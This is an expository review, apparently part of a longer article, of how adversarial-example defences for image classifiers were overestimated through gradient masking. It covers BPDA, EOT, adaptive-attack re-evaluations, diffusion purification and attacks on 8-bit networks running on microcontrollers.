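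BPDA cut thermometer encoding's accuracy from 50% to 0% and PixelDefend's from 46% to 9%. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combined network had trained on examples from the developers' weaker attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

BPDA depends on how well its substitute approximates the defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several preprocessing steps and finds that blurring and JPEG keep images close to the original, whereas diffusion purification makes structured changes even to unattacked images. Treating the purifier as if it did nothing therefore gives a poor gradient, and a defence may survive this form of BPDA only because the substitute approximates it poorly.

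Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ drawn from a set $T$, the attacker follows the average gradient:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

At every step, the attacker draws $n$ transformations, computes a gradient for each and changes the image in the direction of their average. This reduced accuracy against random resizing and padding from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

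When a defence runs a long chain of computation, the attacker can sometimes avoid computing a gradient through it by searching over inputs that the defence leaves unchanged. In theory, this should have worked perfectly against Defense-GAN, which redraws handwritten digits with an image generator, but the generator reproduced its own images imperfectly. A BPDA attack succeeded 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN is the one defence that was only partly broken.

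Carlini (2020) corrected one of the 2018 results in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. He reported that he had re-implemented the defence incorrectly and that the original attack failed against a correct version. An attack adapted with BPDA still cut accuracy to 0.1%, so the conclusion that the defence was ineffective still held.

### What the thirteen developers missed

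After 2018, most developers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether those tests were good enough. Using only well-known techniques, they showed that thirteen defences from leading conferences were all less robust than claimed. By the study's count, nearly all the defence papers had included an adaptive attack, but according to its case notes, three had not. The developers of twelve defences replied and confirmed the results.

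Tramèr and colleagues picked papers to illustrate different ideas, so the sample shows various ways a sincere test can go wrong, but not how often published defences fail. The table lists seven of the thirteen defences, all tested on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was about 8/255 for all but Ensemble Diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Main problem with the original test | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after the new attack |
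|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Gradients valid only over tiny distances | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Too few steps | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | Attack loss did not fit the network | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Numerically unstable gradients | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net | Randomness not averaged at each step | 35% | 15% |
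| Mixup Inference | Averaged finished perturbations instead of gradients | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Loss spent effort on irrelevant detectors | 30% | 11% |

Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to make different predictions about the wrong classes, in the hope that no small change will fool them all. Its developers ran many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD and would tend to fail together. They also ran PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could move a pixel by at most one full budget. From a random start near one edge of the permitted range, it could not reach the other edge. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble was also reported to beat a leading adversarially trained network by 30.4% to 27.8%, which looked suspicious.

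Tramèr and colleagues eliminated most of the apparent robustness by changing the attack's settings one at a time. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Fifty steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Three random restarts lowered it to 7%. They then used a different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and works back towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This attack lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered it to 0%.

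Asymmetrical adversarial training was harder to fault, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive. An ordinary classifier names a class, and then an adversarially trained detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The developers had designed an attack for the complete system. Once the classifier gave a wrong answer, their attack maximised

$$\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x'),$$

where $y$ is the true class and $h_i(x')$ is the score that detector $i$ gives the altered image $x'$. But only one detector matters at that point. If the classifier has called a cat a dog, the attacker has to satisfy the dog detector, and this loss might raise the score of the truck detector instead. The improved attack picks a target class $t$, pushes the classifier towards $t$ until it wins by a small margin, and then maximises $h_t(x')$ alone. Repeating this for all nine wrong classes and keeping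 the best result cut accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

ME-Net deletes random pixels from a picture and reconstructs it from the rest. Its developers tested it with BPDA but still overestimated its robustness. They restarted their attack many times, but each step followed the gradient for a single random deletion. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the published accuracy of 35% under attack, then reduced it to 15% by averaging the gradient over 40 deletions per step. The version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, whereas the same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. They also attacked ME-Net's classifier without the deletion step and could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made the network itself a little more robust, though far less than the published figure suggested.

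EMPIR, another of the thirteen, is particularly relevant to small devices because it combines one full-precision network with two whose activations have only two bits. Such rounding can mask gradients, but the developers had already accounted for this with an approximation. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The developers had reported 13.5% at 0.1, a budget about three times as large.

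### Warning signs and a counterexample

Masking often leaves traces in the published figures. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck, because it could have done at least as well.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Transferred examples cut thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
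- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed. It should, since the attacker could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack has missed.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Tramèr and colleagues also describe subtler signs of a weak attack. Results for Mixup Inference with adversarial training were nearly the same whether or not the attacker took the defence into account, which suggests a poor adaptive attack. In another paper, two standard loss functions that normally perform about equally well gave attack success rates of 8.5% and over 32%. The attack code omitted the usual scaling of the gradient.

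Some developers used the five signs as a checklist and took their absence as evidence that a defence did not depend on masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, which adds learned amounts of random noise inside a network and had passed all five tests in its original evaluation. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked both versions at 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, accuracy was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, lower than that of the network without noise.

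The checklist missed this because the noise weakened PGD without disabling it. PGD still did more damage than a single-step attack, which left accuracy at 71.24%, so the figures were in the expected order. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist for random defences, but say that even this won't catch every case. A warning sign is a good reason to distrust a result, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the result is sound.

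### Debugging the attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) look at how an attack behaves while it runs, as a programmer would when debugging software. They define six indicators, each tied to a particular failure and a likely fix.

| Failure | How to detect it | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation gives an error | BPDA |
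| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, within a tiny distance of the image | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | Keep the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement | More or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The result fools the model used for the attack but not the real defence | Include the missing component |
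| Stuck search | An attack with no budget limit fails | Change the loss |

The tester first checks about ten images for missing gradients and an unstable loss, because either problem would make the full attack pointless. After the full run, the tester checks for silent success, an unfinished search and a wrong target, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails for no known reason, the tester tries an unlimited budget on a small sample.

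Pintor and colleagues applied this to seven defences with known or suspected faults in their evaluations, using 100 images for each. The repaired attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9%, compared with 32% to 95% in the original evaluations. One of the defences combined JPEG compression with a layer that distorts the network's output scores. Adversarial examples computed without the compression left accuracy at 74% and triggered the "wrong target" indicator. Including the compression in the attack through BPDA reduced accuracy to 1%.

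The highest remaining figure was 9%, for k-Winners Take All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. Two indicators still fired for some images, suggesting that the attack could be improved. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the figure to 0.16% or below for both versions they tested, by averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step.

The same experiments show why running one good standard attack is not enough. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, with two different loss functions. Defensive distillation, an early defence that makes a network's output scores extreme, kept 99% accuracy under the usual loss but 0% under the other. The order reversed for a defence that detects adversarial examples, which kept 3% accuracy under the usual loss and 68% under the other.

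The indicators have limits too. The "stuck search" indicator fired for all six recently published robust models that Pintor and colleagues examined, and they called those evaluations unreliable. However, they did not show lower accuracy for any of the six, so the indicator may have detected a weakness in the attack that hardly affected the score. They also found no way to automate the last two fixes in the table, which depend on understanding the particular defence. This fits the view of Tramèr and colleagues that no automatic tool can replace a hand-designed attack. A tester can use the indicators to see that an attack is failing and roughly where, but still has to work out a better loss.

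### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

By 2024 all these techniques were well known, but the same problems kept appearing. Ensemble Everything Everywhere feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and takes predictions from several of its layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by shifting the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then using the third-highest score for each class. The developers reported up to 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, which would have been a major advance. They also found that when they altered a blank image to make the network classify it as a cat, cat-like features appeared. Researchers had previously seen this in robust networks, so it gave some independent reason for optimism.

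Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the developers' public code and first repeated the standard test with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks. They then built up a stronger attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
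| The same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Using whichever of this attack and a separately developed one worked better on each image reduced accuracy to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. The largest drop in the table after AutoAttack, more than 20 points, came from leaving CrossMax out of the attack calculation and then testing the images on the complete defence. This worked because CrossMax was hiding the gradient, and the network without it was similar enough to the complete defence for the adversarial examples to transfer. Omitting part of a defence usually weakens an attack, as it did with JPEG.

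A simple check would have exposed the weak test earlier. The tester replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. Any adequate attack should then find one, but the original attack did so for only 60% of images. Attacks need checking too. One of the defence's developers found a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation that allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence.

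### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification redraws an image by adding noise and then removing it step by step with a diffusion model. DiffPure, the best-known version, originally scored 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Such a figure is hard to trust because the gradient has to pass through many steps of a large model and the result changes from one run to the next.

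Storing every calculation in DiffPure's chain of purification steps takes too much memory, so attackers usually store only the intermediate images and redo each step's calculations while working backwards to compute gradients. In *DiffBreak*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in all the earlier programs they examined for doing this. Using accurate gradients, and still purifying each final image only once, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy from an earlier estimate of 62.11% to 48.05% in ten steps.

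They then purified each image ten times and counted it as robust only if the classifier was right every time. Accuracy fell to 17.19%, but much of that fall reflects the stricter count. If a purified image fools the classifier 10% of the time, it will do so at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had also argued that testing once understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit an image. Their attack lowered accuracy to 22.66% on the ten-attempt measure, and Kassis and colleagues lowered it to 10.16% by running the same attack with corrected gradients. That comparison better isolates the effect of the gradient errors because the measure and the strategy stay the same.

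The appropriate count depends on the attacker's goal. One success in ten is enough for someone who can keep trying to pass a gate. For the roadside detector described earlier, one missed frame would not stop the warning sign from lighting up, so a majority vote over ten purifications would be a better guide. DiffPure scored 39.45% on that measure, but the vote needs ten times the computation of an already slow method.

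Newer versions did not necessarily do better. MimicDiffusion builds a picture from pure noise and uses the original image only to guide the process. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%, but the attack in that evaluation had no meaningful gradient, because standard software does not compute gradients through this kind of guidance by default. With the right gradients, accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote, and 2.73% when a single error in 128 purifications counted as a failure. These tests used 256 images, so a difference of two or three points means little, but the gap between 92.67% and 25.78% is too large to be sampling error.

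Kassis and colleagues also introduced an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, which purification removes less easily. It left DiffPure with about 3% on CIFAR-10, even under a majority vote. The attack limits the change in the picture by a perceptual measure, not by how far each pixel moves, so it doesn't refute a claim about 8/255, but it still matters to an owner worried about real attackers. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard purifiers under this attack and considerably better results for a new one. So far those results come only from the new purifier's developers, just as DiffPure's 70.64% came from its own.

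### When an attack is strong enough

A developer might object that this standard is impossible to meet, because one successful attack breaks a defence, and defending it seems to require showing that no attack could succeed. Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Passing a fixed set of attacks therefore can never prove that a defence is robust, and a critic can always ask for another attack.

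Certified defences avoid the problem by proving a lower bound on robustness. However, Kassis and colleagues note that certificates for diffusion purification cover only small changes and need thousands of random samples per image. A camera running at ten frames a second would have to process tens of thousands of samples every second. Most developers of edge devices will therefore have to rely on failed attacks as evidence of robustness.

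Failed attacks can still be good evidence of robustness, and adversarial training is the clearest example. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD. The 2018 study ran its attacks for at least 100 steps and found 47% in its own test of the method. Neither result rules out a better attack, but the estimate barely changed when experienced attackers tried to lower it.

Tramèr and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of asymmetrical adversarial training to zero, and they explain why they stopped trying. The defence was simple and had no obvious source of gradient masking, and their attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes. Doubling the attack's steps to 200 and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so they concluded that a much lower figure was unlikely. The same test would have lowered Ensemble Diversity's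 accuracy from 48% to 7%.

A developer can therefore report how accuracy changes with the number of steps, restarts and averaged gradients, increasing each until accuracy levels off. This isn't sufficient, because an attack with an unsuitable loss function can converge on a poor solution. The developer also needs to show that the attack succeeds with an unlimited perturbation budget and finds planted adversarial examples, and to try at least one attack that works differently, such as one that uses only the final label. Testing with each component of the defence removed shows which one accounts for the measured robustness and whether it merely obstructs that particular attack.

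An account of which attacks failed, and why, is also useful. Papers usually present only the final attack, so the next developer learns little about how it was found. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this encourages people to reuse an old adaptive attack without adapting it to the new defence. Finally, releasing the code and trained weights lets people with no stake in the defence try to break it. Athalye and colleagues argue against limiting the attacker's computation to fewer than several thousand steps. This applies especially to edge devices, where the defence has milliseconds on a small chip to process each frame, but an attacker with a copy of the model can spend weeks on a server preparing one image.

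## Eight-bit networks on microcontrollers

Before a network runs on a microcontroller, a converter usually turns its numbers into 8-bit integers. The rounding removes some small changes to an image. It also leaves gradient-based attacks without a usable gradient, and some early studies took their failure as a sign of robustness. Two later studies tested 8-bit networks with attacks that do not need the networks' own gradients. One concluded that 8-bit networks resist attacks better than the original networks, while the other concluded that this advantage may not be real.

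### Scale, zero point and rounding

An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, here −128 to 127. To fit ordinary numbers into that range, the converter gives each set of numbers, such as the outputs of one layer, a scale $s$ and a zero point $z$. The scale is the gap between neighbouring values that the integers can express, and the zero point is the integer that stands for zero. The device stores a number $x$ as

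$$q = \operatorname{clip}\left(\operatorname{round}(x/s)+z,\,-128,\,127\right)$$

and reads it back as $\hat{x}=s(q-z)$. Clipping moves any value outside the range to the nearest end.

If a layer's outputs run from −1 to 1.55, a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of −28 cover them exactly. An output of −1 becomes −128, 0 becomes −28 and 1.55 becomes 127. An output of 0.500 becomes 50 − 28 = 22.

Suppose an attacker brightens one pixel by 2/255, or about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this pixel feeds the output with a weight of 0.5. The output rises by 0.004 to 0.504. Dividing by the scale gives 50.4, which rounds to 50, so the device stores 22 again. If the pixel affects nothing else, every later layer receives the same numbers as before and the final scores do not change. An attacker who estimates the gradient by comparing the scores before and after the change gets zero. Calculating the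 gradient from the weights also gives zero, because the rounding function has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps, where the slope is undefined.

The same change can also have too much effect. If the output starts at 0.502, it rises to 0.506, and the stored integer goes from 22 to 23. The next layer's input then rises from 0.50 to 0.51, two and a half times the real change, so the attacker's estimate of the gradient is too large by the same factor.

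### The straight-through estimator

Developers who train networks with rounding in place also need gradients. Their usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds as normal when the network computes its answer but ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write it as

$$y = x + \operatorname{stopgrad}\left[Q(x)-x\right],$$

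where $Q(x)$ is the rounded value and "stopgrad" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. In the forward direction the two $x$ terms cancel and leave $y=Q(x)$. In the backward direction only the first $x$ counts, so the slope is 1.

In the example, the output of 0.504 still rounds to 0.50 in the forward pass, but the attacker now learns that brightening the pixel raises the output. A second step of the same size takes it to 0.508, which rounds to the next integer, and the scores change. Using the straight-through estimator in an attack is BPDA with the identity function as the substitute.

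### Low-bit and binary networks

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether low precision made networks more or less robust. Lin and colleagues traced two earlier claims of robustness to gradient masking. The method behind one claim rounded at random, so its gradients varied from run to run. The other method used a function that flattens at both ends. When Lin and colleagues re-implemented it, the network withstood black-box attacks no better than a full-precision one.

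Using the straight-through estimator, they found that ordinary quantisation made networks easier to fool. A full-precision network on CIFAR-10 classified 94.8% of images correctly without an attack and 39.3% under a single-step attack at 8/255. Accuracy under attack fell to 30.2% at five bits and 19.0% at four. Accuracy without an attack was still 94.7% at five bits, so a developer who checked only that would have seen almost no change.

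Their explanation is that a perturbation tends to grow as it passes through the layers. They compared the first layer's outputs for original and attacked images, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding shrank the difference for small perturbation budgets but enlarged it for budgets above about 3/255. To counter this, they penalise layers that magnify differences, so that perturbations in later layers stay small enough for rounding to remove. The best 5-bit version kept 51.8% accuracy under the single-step attack, though a stronger attack might lower that considerably.

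According to Costa and Pinto's *David and Goliath* (2024), *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that quantising a network's activations could make gradients vanish or explode, while quantising only its weights did not. Attacks that used the network's output scores still fooled it, so quantisation offered only marginal protection.

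Networks with binary weights (−1 or 1) showed gradient masking even with full-precision activations. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, ran twenty steps of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 0% for a full-precision ResNet-18 but only to 27.0% for its binary-weight counterpart, or 17.9% when the attack had 20 random restarts. One network whose activations were also binary kept 78.0%. The binary-weight ResNet-18 showed two familiar signs of masking: extra steps did not improve the attack, and adversarial images made for the full-precision network fooled it more often than a white-box attack did.

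Part of the cause was extreme confidence. A classifier turns its scores $a$ into probabilities $p=\operatorname{softmax}(a)$, and backpropagation starts from $p-y$, where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 120 while the other scores 0, the wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-52}$, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic stores as zero. The probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, so $p-y$ is zero for both classes and the gradient disappears.

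Gupta and Ajanthan multiplied all the scores by a single number $\beta$ before computing the loss:

$$p(\beta)=\operatorname{softmax}(\beta a).$$

With $\beta=0.05$, the scores become 6 and 0, and the wrong class gets a probability of about 0.25%. The ranking of the classes is unchanged, so the network makes the same predictions, but PGD now has a gradient to follow. One of their two methods for choosing $\beta$ keeps the average strength of the signal through the network near 1 and the correct class's probability at least 0.01 below 1. The other picks the value at which the gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the image.

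Rescaled PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.00% for all five binary-weight networks and to below 0.5% for those with binary activations. Adversarial training gave binary networks some real robustness. One adversarially trained binary ResNet-18 kept 41.3% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 40.7% under the rescaled attack, compared with 48.7% and 47.2% for the full-precision version. Gradient masking depended on the details of the quantisation scheme. On ImageNet, where developers usually leave the first and last layers of binary networks in full precision, ordinary PGD succeeded completely.

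### *David and Goliath*

Costa and Pinto examined the question for networks that fit on microcontrollers. Two of the networks perform tasks from MLPerf Tiny, an industry benchmark for very small devices. One classifies CIFAR-10 images, and the other detects whether a small picture contains a person (Visual Wake Words). A third network recognises diseases of coffee plants. Costa and Pinto converted all three to 8-bit and 16-bit form after training, following the rules of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a widely used runtime (the software that executes a network on the chip). Two researchers worked separately on two boards of the same model, the STM NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, and the code is public.

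Costa and Pinto assume an attacker who wants any wrong label, edits images digitally and knows that the network is quantised. In the white-box setting, the attacker also has the weights, scales and zero points. The grey-box attacker sees only confidence scores, and the black-box attacker sees only the final label. Six of the ten attacks need gradients, so Costa and Pinto ran these on the full-precision original and passed the resulting images to the quantised networks. They ran the other four both directly on the quantised networks and by transfer from the original.

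They did not run a white-box attack directly on a quantised network. They argued that the runtime's number format rules out an exact gradient and that the straight-through estimator does not apply to that format. Converting the integers back to floating-point numbers would provide gradients, but they considered attacking the converted network to be another transfer attack.

An attacker does not need an exact gradient, which is unavailable. With the scales and zero points, an attacker could rebuild the network in training software, keep the rounding in the forward pass, and use the straight-through estimator for the backward pass. The attacker could then check the results on the board. The threat model allows this attack, but the experiments do not include it.

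The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for eight of the tests. Without an attack, the full-precision network scored 88.3% and the 8-bit one 87.5%.

| Attack | Full-precision network | 8-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, using images made for the full-precision network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (uses scores) | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, small change to each pixel (uses scores) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
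| Square, limited total change (uses scores) | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Boundary (uses labels) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA (uses labels) | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool (uses gradients) | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, small change to each pixel (uses gradients) | 0.0% | – | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack (mostly uses gradients) | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

Costa and Pinto conclude that 8-bit networks are generally more robust than 16-bit or full-precision ones, and the second column of figures seems to support this for attacks that use scores. But the Square attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that increase the error, did far more damage to the 8-bit network when it first found the changes on the full-precision network. The 8-bit network's accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 29.9%, not 82.3%. Costa and Pinto themselves attribute the difference to gradient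 masking. When they estimated gradients by comparing outputs, 88.2% of the values were zero in the 8-bit network, compared with 70.2% in the full-precision one.

They also conclude that quantisation moves images further from the boundary between right and wrong answers. They measure distance by the L2 size of a change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The Boundary attack needed changes averaging 1.38 on the 8-bit network and 0.19 on the original. However, the transferred Carlini–Wagner images fooled the 8-bit network slightly more often, with changes averaging 0.26. So adversarial examples with much smaller changes existed, and the Boundary attack had failed to find them.

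DeepFool, by contrast, changed images by an average of 0.08, and most of them no longer fooled the network after quantisation. DeepFool stops soon after the original network gives a wrong answer, so a slight shift of the decision boundary is enough to make the classification correct again. Quantisation may well move the boundary a little, but the evidence does not support a factor anywhere near seven.

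Costa and Pinto attribute poor transfer partly to gradients that point in different directions. They report a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the original CIFAR-10 network's gradients and those of both quantised versions, which would mean the directions were unrelated. This is hard to reconcile with the transferred PGD results, in which the 16-bit network's accuracy matched the original's across the whole range of budgets. A 16-bit network differs so little from its original that a measurement fault seems more likely than unrelated gradients.

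The two strongest transferred attacks also reduced the other two 8-bit networks to between 2.2% and 9.5% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack needed changes of less than 0.005 of the pixel range, or little more than one brightness level. Converting a network to 8 bits therefore does little to hinder an attacker who has the full-precision original, and an owner should not count 8-bit arithmetic as a defence.

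### Defences small enough for the chip

Costa and Pinto tested four defences that change how the network is trained and two that clean up the input image first. They counted a defence as successful if accuracy fell less than 20 percentage points below the unprotected network's normal level.

Feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours and smooths the picture, looked best on CIFAR-10. With it, the 8-bit network kept 70.6% accuracy on the transferred AutoAttack images, compared with 9.8% without it. Costa and Pinto chose this test because attacking the cleaned-up input directly can run into gradient masking. But the attacker had made the images for an undefended network and so did not account for the defence, as in SHIELD's original evaluation, which makes the 70.6% weak evidence of robustness.

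On Visual Wake Words, they report that feature squeezing increased the 8-bit network's accuracy without an attack from 91.0% to 96.6%. A filter that removes detail is unlikely to have this effect, and the increase may come from using different test images.

PixelDefend did worse, at 55.2% on the same AutoAttack images. Its image generator has more than two million parameters, too many for these chips. Feature squeezing is light enough to run on a microcontroller with signal-processing hardware.

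The adversarially trained networks faced a better-informed attacker, because Costa and Pinto made new images for each retrained full-precision network before testing its quantised versions. The 8-bit CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples scored 81.8% without an attack, 73.2% under AutoAttack and 18.0% under Carlini–Wagner. The two attacks used very different perturbation budgets, with an average L2 change of 0.03 for AutoAttack and 0.66 for Carlini–Wagner.

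This happened because the study fixed each attack's settings instead of the size of the change, choosing settings just strong enough to push the unprotected full-precision network below the accuracy of guessing. That was a practical way to compare attacks whose size is measured differently, but it doesn't provide a single robustness figure under a stated budget. Costa and Pinto found that any defence that protected the full-precision network also protected the quantised ones. They favour training-based defences for microcontrollers because these add no computation on the device.

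### *Breaking TinyML*

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, get round the rounding by attacking a full-precision imitation of the device's network. Their attacker knows that the network uses 8-bit integers but has no weights and no confidence scores. The attack has four steps:

1. Feed 50,000 images to the device and record the label it gives each one.
2. Train a surrogate on these images and labels. The surrogate is a larger network, already trained on ImageNet, and this second round of training takes ten passes over the data.
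3. Run PGD or a single-step attack on the surrogate, with a budget of 8/255.
4. Send the altered images to the device.

The surrogates agreed with the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network on 82.7% to 83.8% of images. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that this is close enough for attacks to transfer, because an image that crosses a decision boundary in the surrogate will probably cross a similar one in the target. On 1,000 test images, PGD cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The Visual Wake Words network was harder to attack. The single-step attack worked best on it, lowering accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%.

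The 50,000 queries take half an hour to a few hours, depending on the board. The table compares this with the time for the version of the Square attack that makes a small change to each pixel.

| Board | Surrogate, CIFAR-10 | Surrogate, Visual Wake Words | Square, CIFAR-10 | Square, Visual Wake Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 67.8 hours | 43.9 hours |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours | 35.3 hours | 23.6 hours |
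| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 9.3 hours | 9.3 hours |

Huckelberry and colleagues estimated attack times from 1,000 timed queries on each board. The camera's rate of 30 frames per second limits the fastest board, so 50,000 images take 28 minutes. A product that smooths its output over time would slow the attack. If the attacker had to show each image for five frames to get a reliable label, the same number of images would take about 2.3 hours, a delay that would do little to prevent the attack.

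The Square times correspond to about a million queries, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 images. An attacker who needs only a few adversarial images would therefore finish sooner with Square, if the device reveals its scores. The surrogate is faster for more than about 50 images.

### Getting past the sensor

The attack assumes temporary physical access to the device. Huckelberry and colleagues bypass the camera by using a second microcontroller to imitate the sensor and send pixels straight to the chip. They read the answer from an output pin, which might switch on when the device detects a person. Physical access is a realistic assumption for the first two steps, since the attacker can buy a unit and open it at home.

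The results apply differently to somebody else's device, because an attacker who can reach its camera cable could send a picture of an empty street instead of a perturbed one. A faint perturbation would mainly help the attacker if a person also reviews the recorded frames.

Huckelberry and colleagues motivate their work with stickers on number plates and patterns on clothing, which need no such access, but they tested only digital changes calculated for each image. A surrogate could help design a printed pattern, though the 38.0% figure does not measure how well that pattern would work.

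Their choice of queries also favours the attacker. For CIFAR-10 they used training images, and 50,000 is the size of the whole training set. Networks usually label their own training images very accurately, so the device's answers were probably close to the dataset's public labels. An attacker might have obtained much the same surrogate from those labels without querying the device. The evaluation lacks a control to test this, such as a surrogate trained on the public labels with no queries. An attacker who had to gather similar pictures independently might also do worse.

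### Is the attack specific to quantised hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues compare their attack with five others and report that it beats every score-based attack on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network by more than 20 points. The figures for those five come from Costa and Pinto, and nobody reran the attacks on the new networks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed.

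| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8-bit | CIFAR-10, full precision | Visual Wake Words, 8-bit | Visual Wake Words, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with PGD | 47.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Surrogate with single step | 35.3 | 33.7 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Square, small change to each pixel (copied) | 5.2 | 82.2 | 5.0 | 53.7 |
| Square, limited total change (copied) | 19.7 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 46.0 |
| Boundary (copied) | 81.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

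The two sets of figures describe different trained networks. Without an attack, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network scored 85.3% in the new study and 87.5% in the old one, and the Visual Wake Words networks scored 86.1% and 91.0%. The attack budgets differ even more, since the surrogate attack could change each pixel by about 0.03 of its range and the Square attack in the third row by only about 0.01. Square might have done much better with three times the budget. Running it again at 8/255 on the new networks would have allowed a direct comparison.

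The comparison also omits the most damaging earlier results. Transferred Carlini–Wagner images had already cut an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.6%, with changes of about 0.01. That attacker had the full-precision original, so the surrogate attack is still interesting as a test against an attacker who has only labels, but it was not the first evidence that an attack could get past the missing gradients of an 8-bit network.

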